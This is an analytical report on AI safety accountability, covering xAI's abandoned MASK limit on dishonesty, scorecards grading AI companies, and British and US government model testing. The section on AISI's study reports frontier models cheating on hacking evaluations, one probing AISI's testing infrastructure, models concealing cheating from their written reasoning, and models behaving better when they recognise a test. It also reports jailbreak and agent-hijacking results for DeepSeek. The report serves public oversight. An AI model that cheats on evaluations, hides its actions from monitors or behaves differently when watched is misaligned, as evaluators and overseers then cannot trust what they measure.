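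MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers ask the model about something in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. They also put it in a situation where it has a reason to lie, and compare the answers. A response counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and it explicitly contradicts them. The two rates that xAI uses are therefore

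$$\text{dishonesty}=\frac{\text{lies}}{\text{questions}},\qquad \text{honesty}=1-\text{dishonesty}.$$

An evasive answer is not a lie by this definition, so it raises the honesty rate.

On August 26, six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training had taught the model to answer any question that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. The company wrote that it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general-purpose assistant, and that the result therefore did not "currently pose serious concerns". xAI rated the model's overall risk as low.

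Gallagher describes xAI's defence as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. That is a fair reading, but xAI did not mention the threshold in the model card, so a reader who had not seen the framework would not have known that the model had exceeded a limit.

The passage that sets the limit makes no exception for coding tools. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Stein-Perlman argued that the limit applied regardless of a model's abilities or intended use. In the same model card, xAI acknowledged that developers could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as the reason for running most of its usual safety tests. Gallagher adds that coding agents may carry a greater risk of loss of control because they take actions as well as answer questions.

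The December 2025 version of the framework contains a broader exception. xAI (2025) allows that the benefits of a particular "type of release" may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, for example when giving trusted defenders a model with dangerous cyber abilities. Even with such a clause, the August explanation would have been weak, because xAI only predicted how people would use the product and did not weigh any benefits against the risk.

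Exceeding the limit did not necessarily make the model dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought that MASK had almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, and that xAI had chosen a poor rule. If he is right, xAI may have been correct that the risk was low. But it had promised to judge its models by this test, and then released one that failed. The company had not replied to Stein-Perlman when he reposted *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* a week later.

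The coding exemption cannot explain the September case, because xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a general-purpose model, which can answer with or without reasoning first. The model lied on 47% of questions with reasoning and 63% without. Gallagher does not mention this case, though it is harder to defend than that of the coding model. xAI was selling both modes, although it could reply that the model passed in one of them.

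The company also tested a short instruction to answer truthfully, which reduced the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the faster mode would still have failed. xAI wrote in one part of the card that it had deployed an honesty instruction, and in another that the deployed instructions contained nothing explicit about avoiding deception. It advised developers who needed a truthful model to turn on reasoning and add the instruction themselves.

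### What a score of 49% can prove

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists a dishonesty rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, released in November 2025, so the model passed by one percentage point. Gallagher also writes that the model was just below the threshold, but mistakenly calls the figure an "honesty rate of 49%", which would mean a dishonesty rate of 51%, over the limit.

A result this close to a limit is suspicious because a developer can lower a score slightly by choosing among versions of the model, changing the standing instructions or running the test again. A developer that starts at 52% has a reason to keep adjusting until the score falls below 50%, and little reason to continue after that.

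The margin is also smaller than the test's random error. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a sample of the situations in which a model might lie, the 95% range around the score is

$$0.49\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49\times0.51}{1000}}\approx 0.49\pm0.03,$$

or about 46% to 52%. The result therefore cannot establish that the model's underlying rate is below one half. Suppose that a model's true rate is 51% and that each test uses 1,000 fresh questions. It would score below 50% about a quarter of the time. A developer who ran five such tests and reported only the best would get a passing score about three times in four.

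Some honest results will fall just below any limit, so a single score of 49% can't show whether the developer adjusted the model until it passed or tested it once and published the result. A cluster of scores just below 50% across many models, with few just above, would be better evidence. A record of every test xAI ran on Grok 4.1 would be better still.

While the limit was in force, xAI released three configurations that scored just below it, at 46%, 47% and 49%, and none that scored just above it. This looks like a cluster, but three scores from two models are too few to establish a pattern.

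| Model and mode | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Version of MASK |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | Original |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Original |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Original |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | Modified |
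| Grok 4.20, several agents | April 2026 | Not reported | Modified |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Regraded |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | Regraded |

xAI had already released two configurations that were well over the limit and published their scores. A company willing to do that had little need to manipulate a third result. The 49% was also worse than the 43% that xAI gave for the older Grok 4, which is not what one would expect if it had been trying hard to make the new model look honest. The evidence that xAI ignored its limit is much stronger than the evidence that it gamed the test.

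### What happened to xAI's limit

xAI kept the MASK limit in its framework of December 2025. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27% on what the company called a modified version of MASK. It gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents. That is a reasonable technical explanation, but it means that xAI offered this mode without showing that it met the limit.

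xAI then dropped the limit, and the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 describes its approach to loss of control without naming MASK or giving a maximum rate of lying (xAI, 2026). xAI promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", and it bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the dishonesty rate as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

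The score in that card, 0.67%, came from a version that xAI calls MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. There is a good argument for this, because an actor who speaks a false line is not deceiving anyone. But xAI decided which of its own model's answers counted as obvious role-play. The card gives no score for Grok 4.1 under the new grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 49% came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

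xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, nearly three times that of Grok 4.5. It is still very low, but under the June framework there is no published figure at which such a rise would become a problem. In the same card, xAI states that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The June framework mentions risk tiers and safety margins for such dangers, but its sections on assessing and accepting risk give no scores that would let an outsider check the claim.

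### Three routes to a pass

OpenAI reached its favourable verdict by reading a condition into a rule. Any company that both writes and interprets its own rules can do this. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a company that drafts a safety framework usually resolves the ambiguities itself. Outsiders know how OpenAI interpreted its rule because the company explained its reading in the system card. Without that explanation, they might have noticed that some safeguards were missing but would not have known why.

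Google's route was to choose which model counted as tested. A product such as Deep Think combines a trained model with instructions, tools and extra computing power, and changing any of these can alter what it can do. A developer that defines "the model" as the trained weights alone can improve everything else and keep citing the old results. This is the hardest of the three routes for outsiders to detect because they cannot see which model they are using, and Gallagher had to infer it from a release date.

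xAI exempted a type of product. Exemptions can be sensible, since a test of conversational honesty may matter less for a tool that mostly edits code. But a company can list its exemptions before it sees the results, and a reader should be more sceptical of one that first appears beside a failing score. xAI's case was the easiest to check because both the limit and the scores were public, and anyone could see that 71.9% was more than half.

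xAI's clear numerical rule gave critics an unusually strong case against it, while Google's vaguer phrase "material increase" left room for argument. California can now penalise large developers for breaking their published frameworks, which gives them a further reason to avoid precise limits. Under xAI's current framework, a model could again lie on 71.9% of MASK questions without exceeding any published limit.

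## Scorecards that do give failing grades

xAI dropped its published limit on lying at the end of June 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the company an F for safety, using evidence it had gathered before the change. DeepSeek and Mistral failed too. The institute works mostly from public information, so it doesn't need a company's permission to publish a bad grade.

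### How the AI Safety Index works

For the summer 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The domains contain 37 indicators in total, each covering a single practice or result, such as whether the company pays people who find safety flaws in its models.

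Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Of the 54 domain grades, 18 were Fs. Six of those were in existential safety, where no company did better than a D+.

The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey sent to each company. They arrange it in grading sheets, which also describe the relevant laws. The experts read the sheets for the domains they specialize in and give each company a letter grade in each one. They grade against fixed standards rather than on a curve, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Staff then convert the letters to numbers, average them within each domain and average the six domain scores.

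An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. Suppose three experts give a company a D+, a D- and an F in one domain. Its score is

$$\frac{1.3+0.7+0}{3}\approx 0.67,$$

which is just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. The company fails the domain although two of the three experts passed it.

xAI's overall score of 0.65 was a near miss of this kind. If its average in a single domain had been 0.3 higher, about the step from a D to a D+, it would have reached 0.70 and passed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed that xAI should fail. Anthropic's 2.66 was equally close to a B-.

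The institute itself misapplied one of these boundaries in its full report. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C, as the tables show, but one paragraph calls it a C+.

### A year of grades

The United Nations University's *AI safety alert* reports that Meta failed in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in December 2024, and that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. The institute has published three editions since.

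| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
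| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Some of these grade changes mean very little. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C in 2026 reflected a drop of only 0.03 in its score. The grading itself changed during the year in which DeepSeek failed, passed and failed again, so those results don't necessarily reflect changes in the company's practices. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* warned that it was scoring Chinese companies on norms of self-governance that are less prominent in China. In the winter 2025 edition, the experts gave Chinese companies credit for practices that domestic regulation required. By July 2026, two of the eight winter experts had left, one new expert had joined, and the institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use.

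The experts gave more specific reasons for xAI's grade. They cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. They also criticised xAI for publishing no tests of its models' ability to do AI research and for not specifying who decides what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the last two editions, even though the company gave up its general promise to pause during that time. One expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts also praised the framework's detailed definitions and its provisions for outside review, and may have thought these outweighed the lost promise. A reader who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

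### Scoring what companies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, left less to the graders' discretion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria with fixed weights and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

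Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. There is no pass mark, but all twelve companies scored below 35%, which would be a failing grade in most schools. The researchers took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

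OpenAI's score for setting a risk tolerance, a category under risk analysis, shows how the weights work. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or has an economic cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 50% for describing its tolerance in words and 10% for partly quantifying it, since it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. It got 0% for a fully quantified tolerance. The average of the three is 20%.

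That sub-item makes up 80% of the category. The other 20% is for how the company chose its tolerance, for example whether it consulted regulators or the public, and OpenAI scored zero. Its score for the category is therefore

$$0.80\times 20\% + 0.20\times 0\% = 16\%.$$

The category has a weight of 35% within risk analysis, so it adds

$$0.35\times 16 = 5.6$$

points to the level above. The remaining 65% is for turning the tolerance into thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI scored 34% there, which adds 22.1 points, for a total of 27.7, or 28% after rounding. Risk analysis is in turn a quarter of the overall score. Everything OpenAI wrote about its risk tolerance therefore contributed 1.4 points to its 33%.

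By the same arithmetic, a company could raise its score with little work. If OpenAI got full marks for defining its tolerance, its score for the category would rise from 16% to 80% and its overall score from 33% to about 39%, well ahead of Anthropic. It might need to add only a few paragraphs giving a severity and a probability for each danger. The researchers would award the marks even if the tolerance was much too high, because they check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good.

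### Who fails depends on what counts

Stelling and colleagues gave their four areas equal weight, which is reasonable but determines which company comes first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it scored 49% for governance and OpenAI scored 35%. Without governance, OpenAI would lead 33% to 29%.

Different scorecards disagree by much more. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but they report that AI Lab Watch gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, in which Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail and Google hedges more. AI Lab Watch also considered what companies do, including the safety research they publish. Both rankings can be right, because a company can be better at writing promises than at safety work, or the reverse. For example, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation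 results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card.

Assessors also have their own interests. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, and G42 then came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this. The score may be accurate, since people who know the criteria can help a company meet them, but SaferAI's help makes it weaker evidence that G42 manages risk better than Meta, which came fourth.

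The Future of Life Institute may grade too harshly because it advocates for regulation, just as an evaluator that depends on a company for access may be too lenient. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the July 2025 grades showed that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and called for binding safety standards, a campaign that bad grades help. Outside experts assign the grades, but the institute picks the experts, the indicators and the evidence they read.

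### What to do about silence

Assessors who rely on public information have to decide how to mark a company that discloses nothing. Buck Shlegeris describes this as a choice between giving companies the right incentives and giving readers an accurate estimate. If silence earns a low mark, companies have a reason to disclose, but the mark may be wrong. If the assessor makes a best guess instead, any company that is worse than the guess does better by keeping quiet.

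Suppose four companies have security worth 20, 40, 60 and 80 marks out of 100, and only they know it. An assessor who gives zero for silence gives all four a reason to disclose their security. An assessor who assumes the average of 50 gives only the best two a reason to disclose. A clever assessor would then lower the guess to 30, the average of the two silent companies, and the company with 40 would disclose as well. Only the worst company would still be silent, and the assessor could correctly give it 20.

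In this simple example, a good enough guess still penalises companies for staying silent. This works only if companies have nothing to lose by disclosing information. A company with excellent security may say little because a full description would help attackers, and a low mark would then be a mistake that its own staff could recognise.

Something like this happened to AI Lab Watch. It initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and according to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind said that this made the scorecard less credible or less usable. They may have been right about Google's security, but outsiders could not check. Even a mistaken objection of this kind reduces a scorecard's influence, because employees are among the people best placed to press a company to improve.

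The Future of Life Institute avoids this argument by not grading how well companies protect their models' weights, since they rarely disclose it. That is fair to Google, but it means that a company with terrible security loses no marks for it. The problem still arises in the governance domain, where some experts found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F there.

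Public scorecards therefore give their worst grades to companies that publish little, while reviews such as METR's mainly find problems at companies that share a lot. Someone who read only the reviews might think Anthropic was the industry's worst offender, even though the scorecards rank it best.

Answering the institute's survey seems to improve a company's grade, or at least to coincide with a better one. Meta didn't answer in late 2025 but did in 2026, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in late 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth to seventh. Taking part is only one of the 37 indicators, though, and there were other reasons for both companies' ranks to change.

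The problem mostly disappears when an assessment grades transparency, because a company that discloses nothing should then get a low mark. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers thirteen companies. Seven submitted reports on their own models, and the Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company therefore could not avoid assessment by declining to take part.

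### Ranking models instead of companies

Assessors can also test the models directly, which gives them results that don't depend on what companies disclose. On December 1, 2026, *Toward a safer future*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines the two rates, giving refusals more weight, because a model that refused everything would get the top score if only refusals counted. It uses four public test sets and one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold when a user tries to get around them.

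Industry influenced what the index covers. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that its industry partners had identified as the most concerning. It developed an accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and 24 other organisations supported the work. Several of these partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Naver and AI21, build models. The conflict of interest looks mild, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are not among the partners and the chosen harms leave little room to argue for self-serving exceptions.

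The narrow scope matters more. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. It also measures whether a model declines to help, rather than what the model could do if it didn't decline. A high score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Artificial Analysis also doesn't set a score at which a model fails.

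Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. This is realistic, because a person who downloads a model can leave the filters off. As a result, an open model may score lower than a closed one with identical training. The lower score would reflect a real consequence of releasing the weights, but it would understate the model's safety for buyers who use it through a service with good filters.

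### What low grades have changed

The Future of Life Institute says in the two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The most plausible example of this pressure working is on whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Index with a public whistleblowing policy, and the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs. In December it reported that Anthropic had promised to do so soon, and Anthropic had published its policy by the following summer.

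The timing is consistent with the Index having worked, but Anthropic may have had other reasons. Anthropic also had the best grade, so this is not a case of a failing grade forcing a change. The other three companies had still not published a full policy. OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed that it contained highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Embarrassment over that specific disclosure may have influenced OpenAI more than a letter grade could.

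The institute can also point to better participation. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the winter edition, called it "a win for transparency" that five leading companies had answered the survey. The number was still five in 2026, but only because Meta joined as xAI dropped out.

Companies that failed did less. Zhipu AI got an F in July 2025 and was advised to publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. A year later the company, by then renamed Z.ai, still had not published one, and neither had DeepSeek. xAI got a D in July 2025 and published a finished framework the next month, but it had promised one long before the grade.

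Other practices got worse while the institute was grading them. In July 2025 it credited Anthropic with the only trials that tested whether a model helps human participants with biologically dangerous tasks. A year later it reported that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute examined. Four of the leading companies also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause while the institute was grading their frameworks.

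Stelling and colleagues write that research suggests companies often respond to public evaluation. None of the four works they cite is about AI companies, and one, presumably cited by mistake, is a survey of contraceptive use among Nigerian school pupils. The claim is plausible for companies that compete for staff who care about safety, but the Index's record so far includes only one possible example of this and several counterexamples.

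### Coming first with a C+

The experts grade each company against a fixed standard, but most readers see a ranking. Even *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), which is highly critical of Anthropic, opens by calling it "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". Those experts had given Anthropic a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety.

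Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments rather than the ranking of companies. But the institute's own report encourages readers to focus on the ranking. Its first key finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top", and another is that Mistral came "dead last".

Rankings are useful to customers and job applicants, who have to choose among the companies that exist and want to know which is best. Shlegeris thinks that making companies easy to compare helps put pressure on them but probably makes them less willing to share private information. METR needed such information for its Frontier Risk Report and avoided comparisons in it.

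A ranking doesn't show whether any of these companies is safe enough, because it stays the same if they all get worse together. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fell slightly, but they kept first, second and third place.

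## Government testing in Britain and the United States

A government could test a model before its release and then forbid the release, which neither METR nor the Future of Life Institute can do. Britain and the United States both have testing bodies that get access to models before release, but neither country has given its testers the power to block one.

### What the two bodies do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers areas it calls "critical to national security and public safety". To test cyberattack skills, AISI uses 95 short hacking tasks and a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. Companies let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that it can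 measure what a model can do.

AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July 2026, describes the institute's role as evaluating models and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public." The institute does not approve or refuse models, and Britain has no AI law under which it could stop a release. AISI usually presents its results as a ranking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. The same result could be quoted in an OpenAI advertisement or in a critic's warning.

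The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agency had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities.

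In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" but added, "we're not going to regulate it."

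CAISI has no authority of its own to restrict a model, but the Commerce Department can do so by other means. In June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

### A threshold that outsiders can't see

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the leading role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The order calls for a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it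 to other trusted partners.

A high score therefore leads to early government access, and the order has no provision for refusing a model. It states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

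A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the agency publish. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the agency had stopped publishing its research and that the administration had asked agency officials to report informally to a White House office.

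The agency also lacked a permanent head. The administration had removed one director in April after four days, over his ties to Anthropic, and his successor resigned in July. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought moving closer to the president could bring the agency more money and influence. CAISSI still issues guidance, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring the extra help people get from AI.

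The NSA's tests are no more visible. When the White House finished designing them in August, an official did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were participating. The public may have no way of knowing whether the NSA has already reached an alarming conclusion about a model.

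### Five models that tried to cheat

AISI has continued to publish. In July 2026, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported unflattering results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model made 475 attempts at hacking tasks that required finding a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system. The tasks came with rules about what the model could attack. The paper defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat.

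A separate AI model read the record of each run and marked attempts to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people identified by hand. The monitor still missed some cases, so AISI treats the results as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
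|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Together, the five models cheated in about 11% of 2,375 runs. If the runs were independent, the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is too large to be due to chance, but the three OpenAI models are too close together to rank. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI took as a sign that training details matter as well as capability.

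Models searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for answers and attacked systems that were not their targets. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI believes the model could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

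Cheating makes a score hard to interpret, and it can count against the model. In a hacking test, success is evidence of danger, so a model that finds the answer online looks more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed without cheating, 10 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 70% if the tester counts the cheating as success, 60% if the tester counts it as failure, and $60/90$, or about 67%, if the tester discards those runs. If the danger threshold is 65%, the verdict depends on which method the tester chooses.

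A company that wants to rule out a dangerous capability could reasonably argue for the lowest figure. But a model that gets the answer by breaking into the testing software has shown some hacking ability, even if it avoided the skill the task was meant to measure, so counting that run as an ordinary failure discards evidence of danger.

AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge it has not missed any successful cheating. Evaluators under pressure to keep up with releases may not have enough time for this review. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

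### Why no model failed

AISI measured how often the models tried to cheat but did not say what rate would be too high. Companies' capability thresholds do not set a limit either, because they concern what a model can do rather than whether it follows the rules. xAI's former limit on lying shows that a company can set a maximum rate for bad behaviour, but no such limit applied to these results.

All five models would have failed under a rule against any attempt to cheat. That verdict would have been a strong statement about the state of the technology, but little help to anyone choosing between the models. AISI also cautioned that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive, and that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

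I don't think AISI's dependence on companies explains why it gave no verdict. It needs OpenAI and Anthropic to give it models with their filters off, yet it named their models and published a cheating rate for each. An institute protecting its access would more likely have reported a single average or left out the names. The simpler explanation is that AISI had no standard to judge the models against and no power to act if they fell short.

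### CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek

CAISI was much harsher about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without an agreement. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, mentions no involvement by the company.

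Some of the results were alarming. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

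But CAISI also marked DeepSeek down for things that have little to do with safety. It found that the models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption", though being expensive or unpopular doesn't make a model more dangerous. CAISI treated the limited adoption of DeepSeek's models as a shortcoming, yet it also presented the rapid growth in their downloads as a concern. In the same announcement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

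NIST's May 2026 announcement about testing American companies' models describes collaboration and product improvements. It gives the number of evaluations but no results from any of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The companies publish some findings themselves. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes one from CAISI.

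The DeepSeek evaluation was also gentler on American models. They responded to 8% of overtly malicious requests, which could have been the main finding of a report on those models. Instead, it became the standard of good behaviour because DeepSeek responded to 94%.

### Models, access or politics

Differences between the models explain part of the contrast, because a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by wording. Access probably explains some of it too. An evaluator can publish what it likes about a model that anyone can download, but a company that shares an unreleased model will want some control over what the evaluator publishes.

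There is also direct evidence of political influence. The administration's AI Action Plan instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd praised the agency for comparing Chinese models with American ones "in a public fashion" and for becoming a trusted resource for America's leading developers. CAISI's list of publications on the NIST site also includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. Either the pause had exceptions or CAISI did not apply it immediately.

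The British institute, AISI, used a neutral tone when it reported that a Chinese model was behind its American rivals. It judged DeepSeek's later V4-Pro to be comparable on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, and added that the gap had narrowed since 2025. AISI ran a narrower test on a different model, so its findings can't be used to judge whether CAISI's jailbreaking results were right. But its report suggests that CAISI could have described DeepSeek's weaker performance more neutrally.

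Access and nationality coincide in the published record, so their effects can't be separated. CAISI's announced testing agreements are with American developers, while the Chinese models it has reported on are open-weight. One of its American reference models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. CAISI could have tested it without permission and published a similar list of its shortcomings, but used it as a point of comparison instead. That suggests politics played a part, but it is only one case, and CAISI may not have wanted to strain its existing agreement with OpenAI.

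Publishing the 40 or more evaluations would help show whether CAISI judged American models and DeepSeek's by the same standard. If it criticised American models as sharply in private as it criticised DeepSeek's in public, it judged them even-handedly but published selectively. If its private criticism of American models was milder, readers would still need to compare the test results to know whether the difference was justified.

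### When a model may know it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, the rate that testers observe is

$$r\times 1\% + (1-r)\times 10\%.$$

A model that recognises half of its tests would misbehave in 5.5% of them, and one that recognises 95% would misbehave in about 1.5%. The second model would look much safer, although the two behave identically in the real world.

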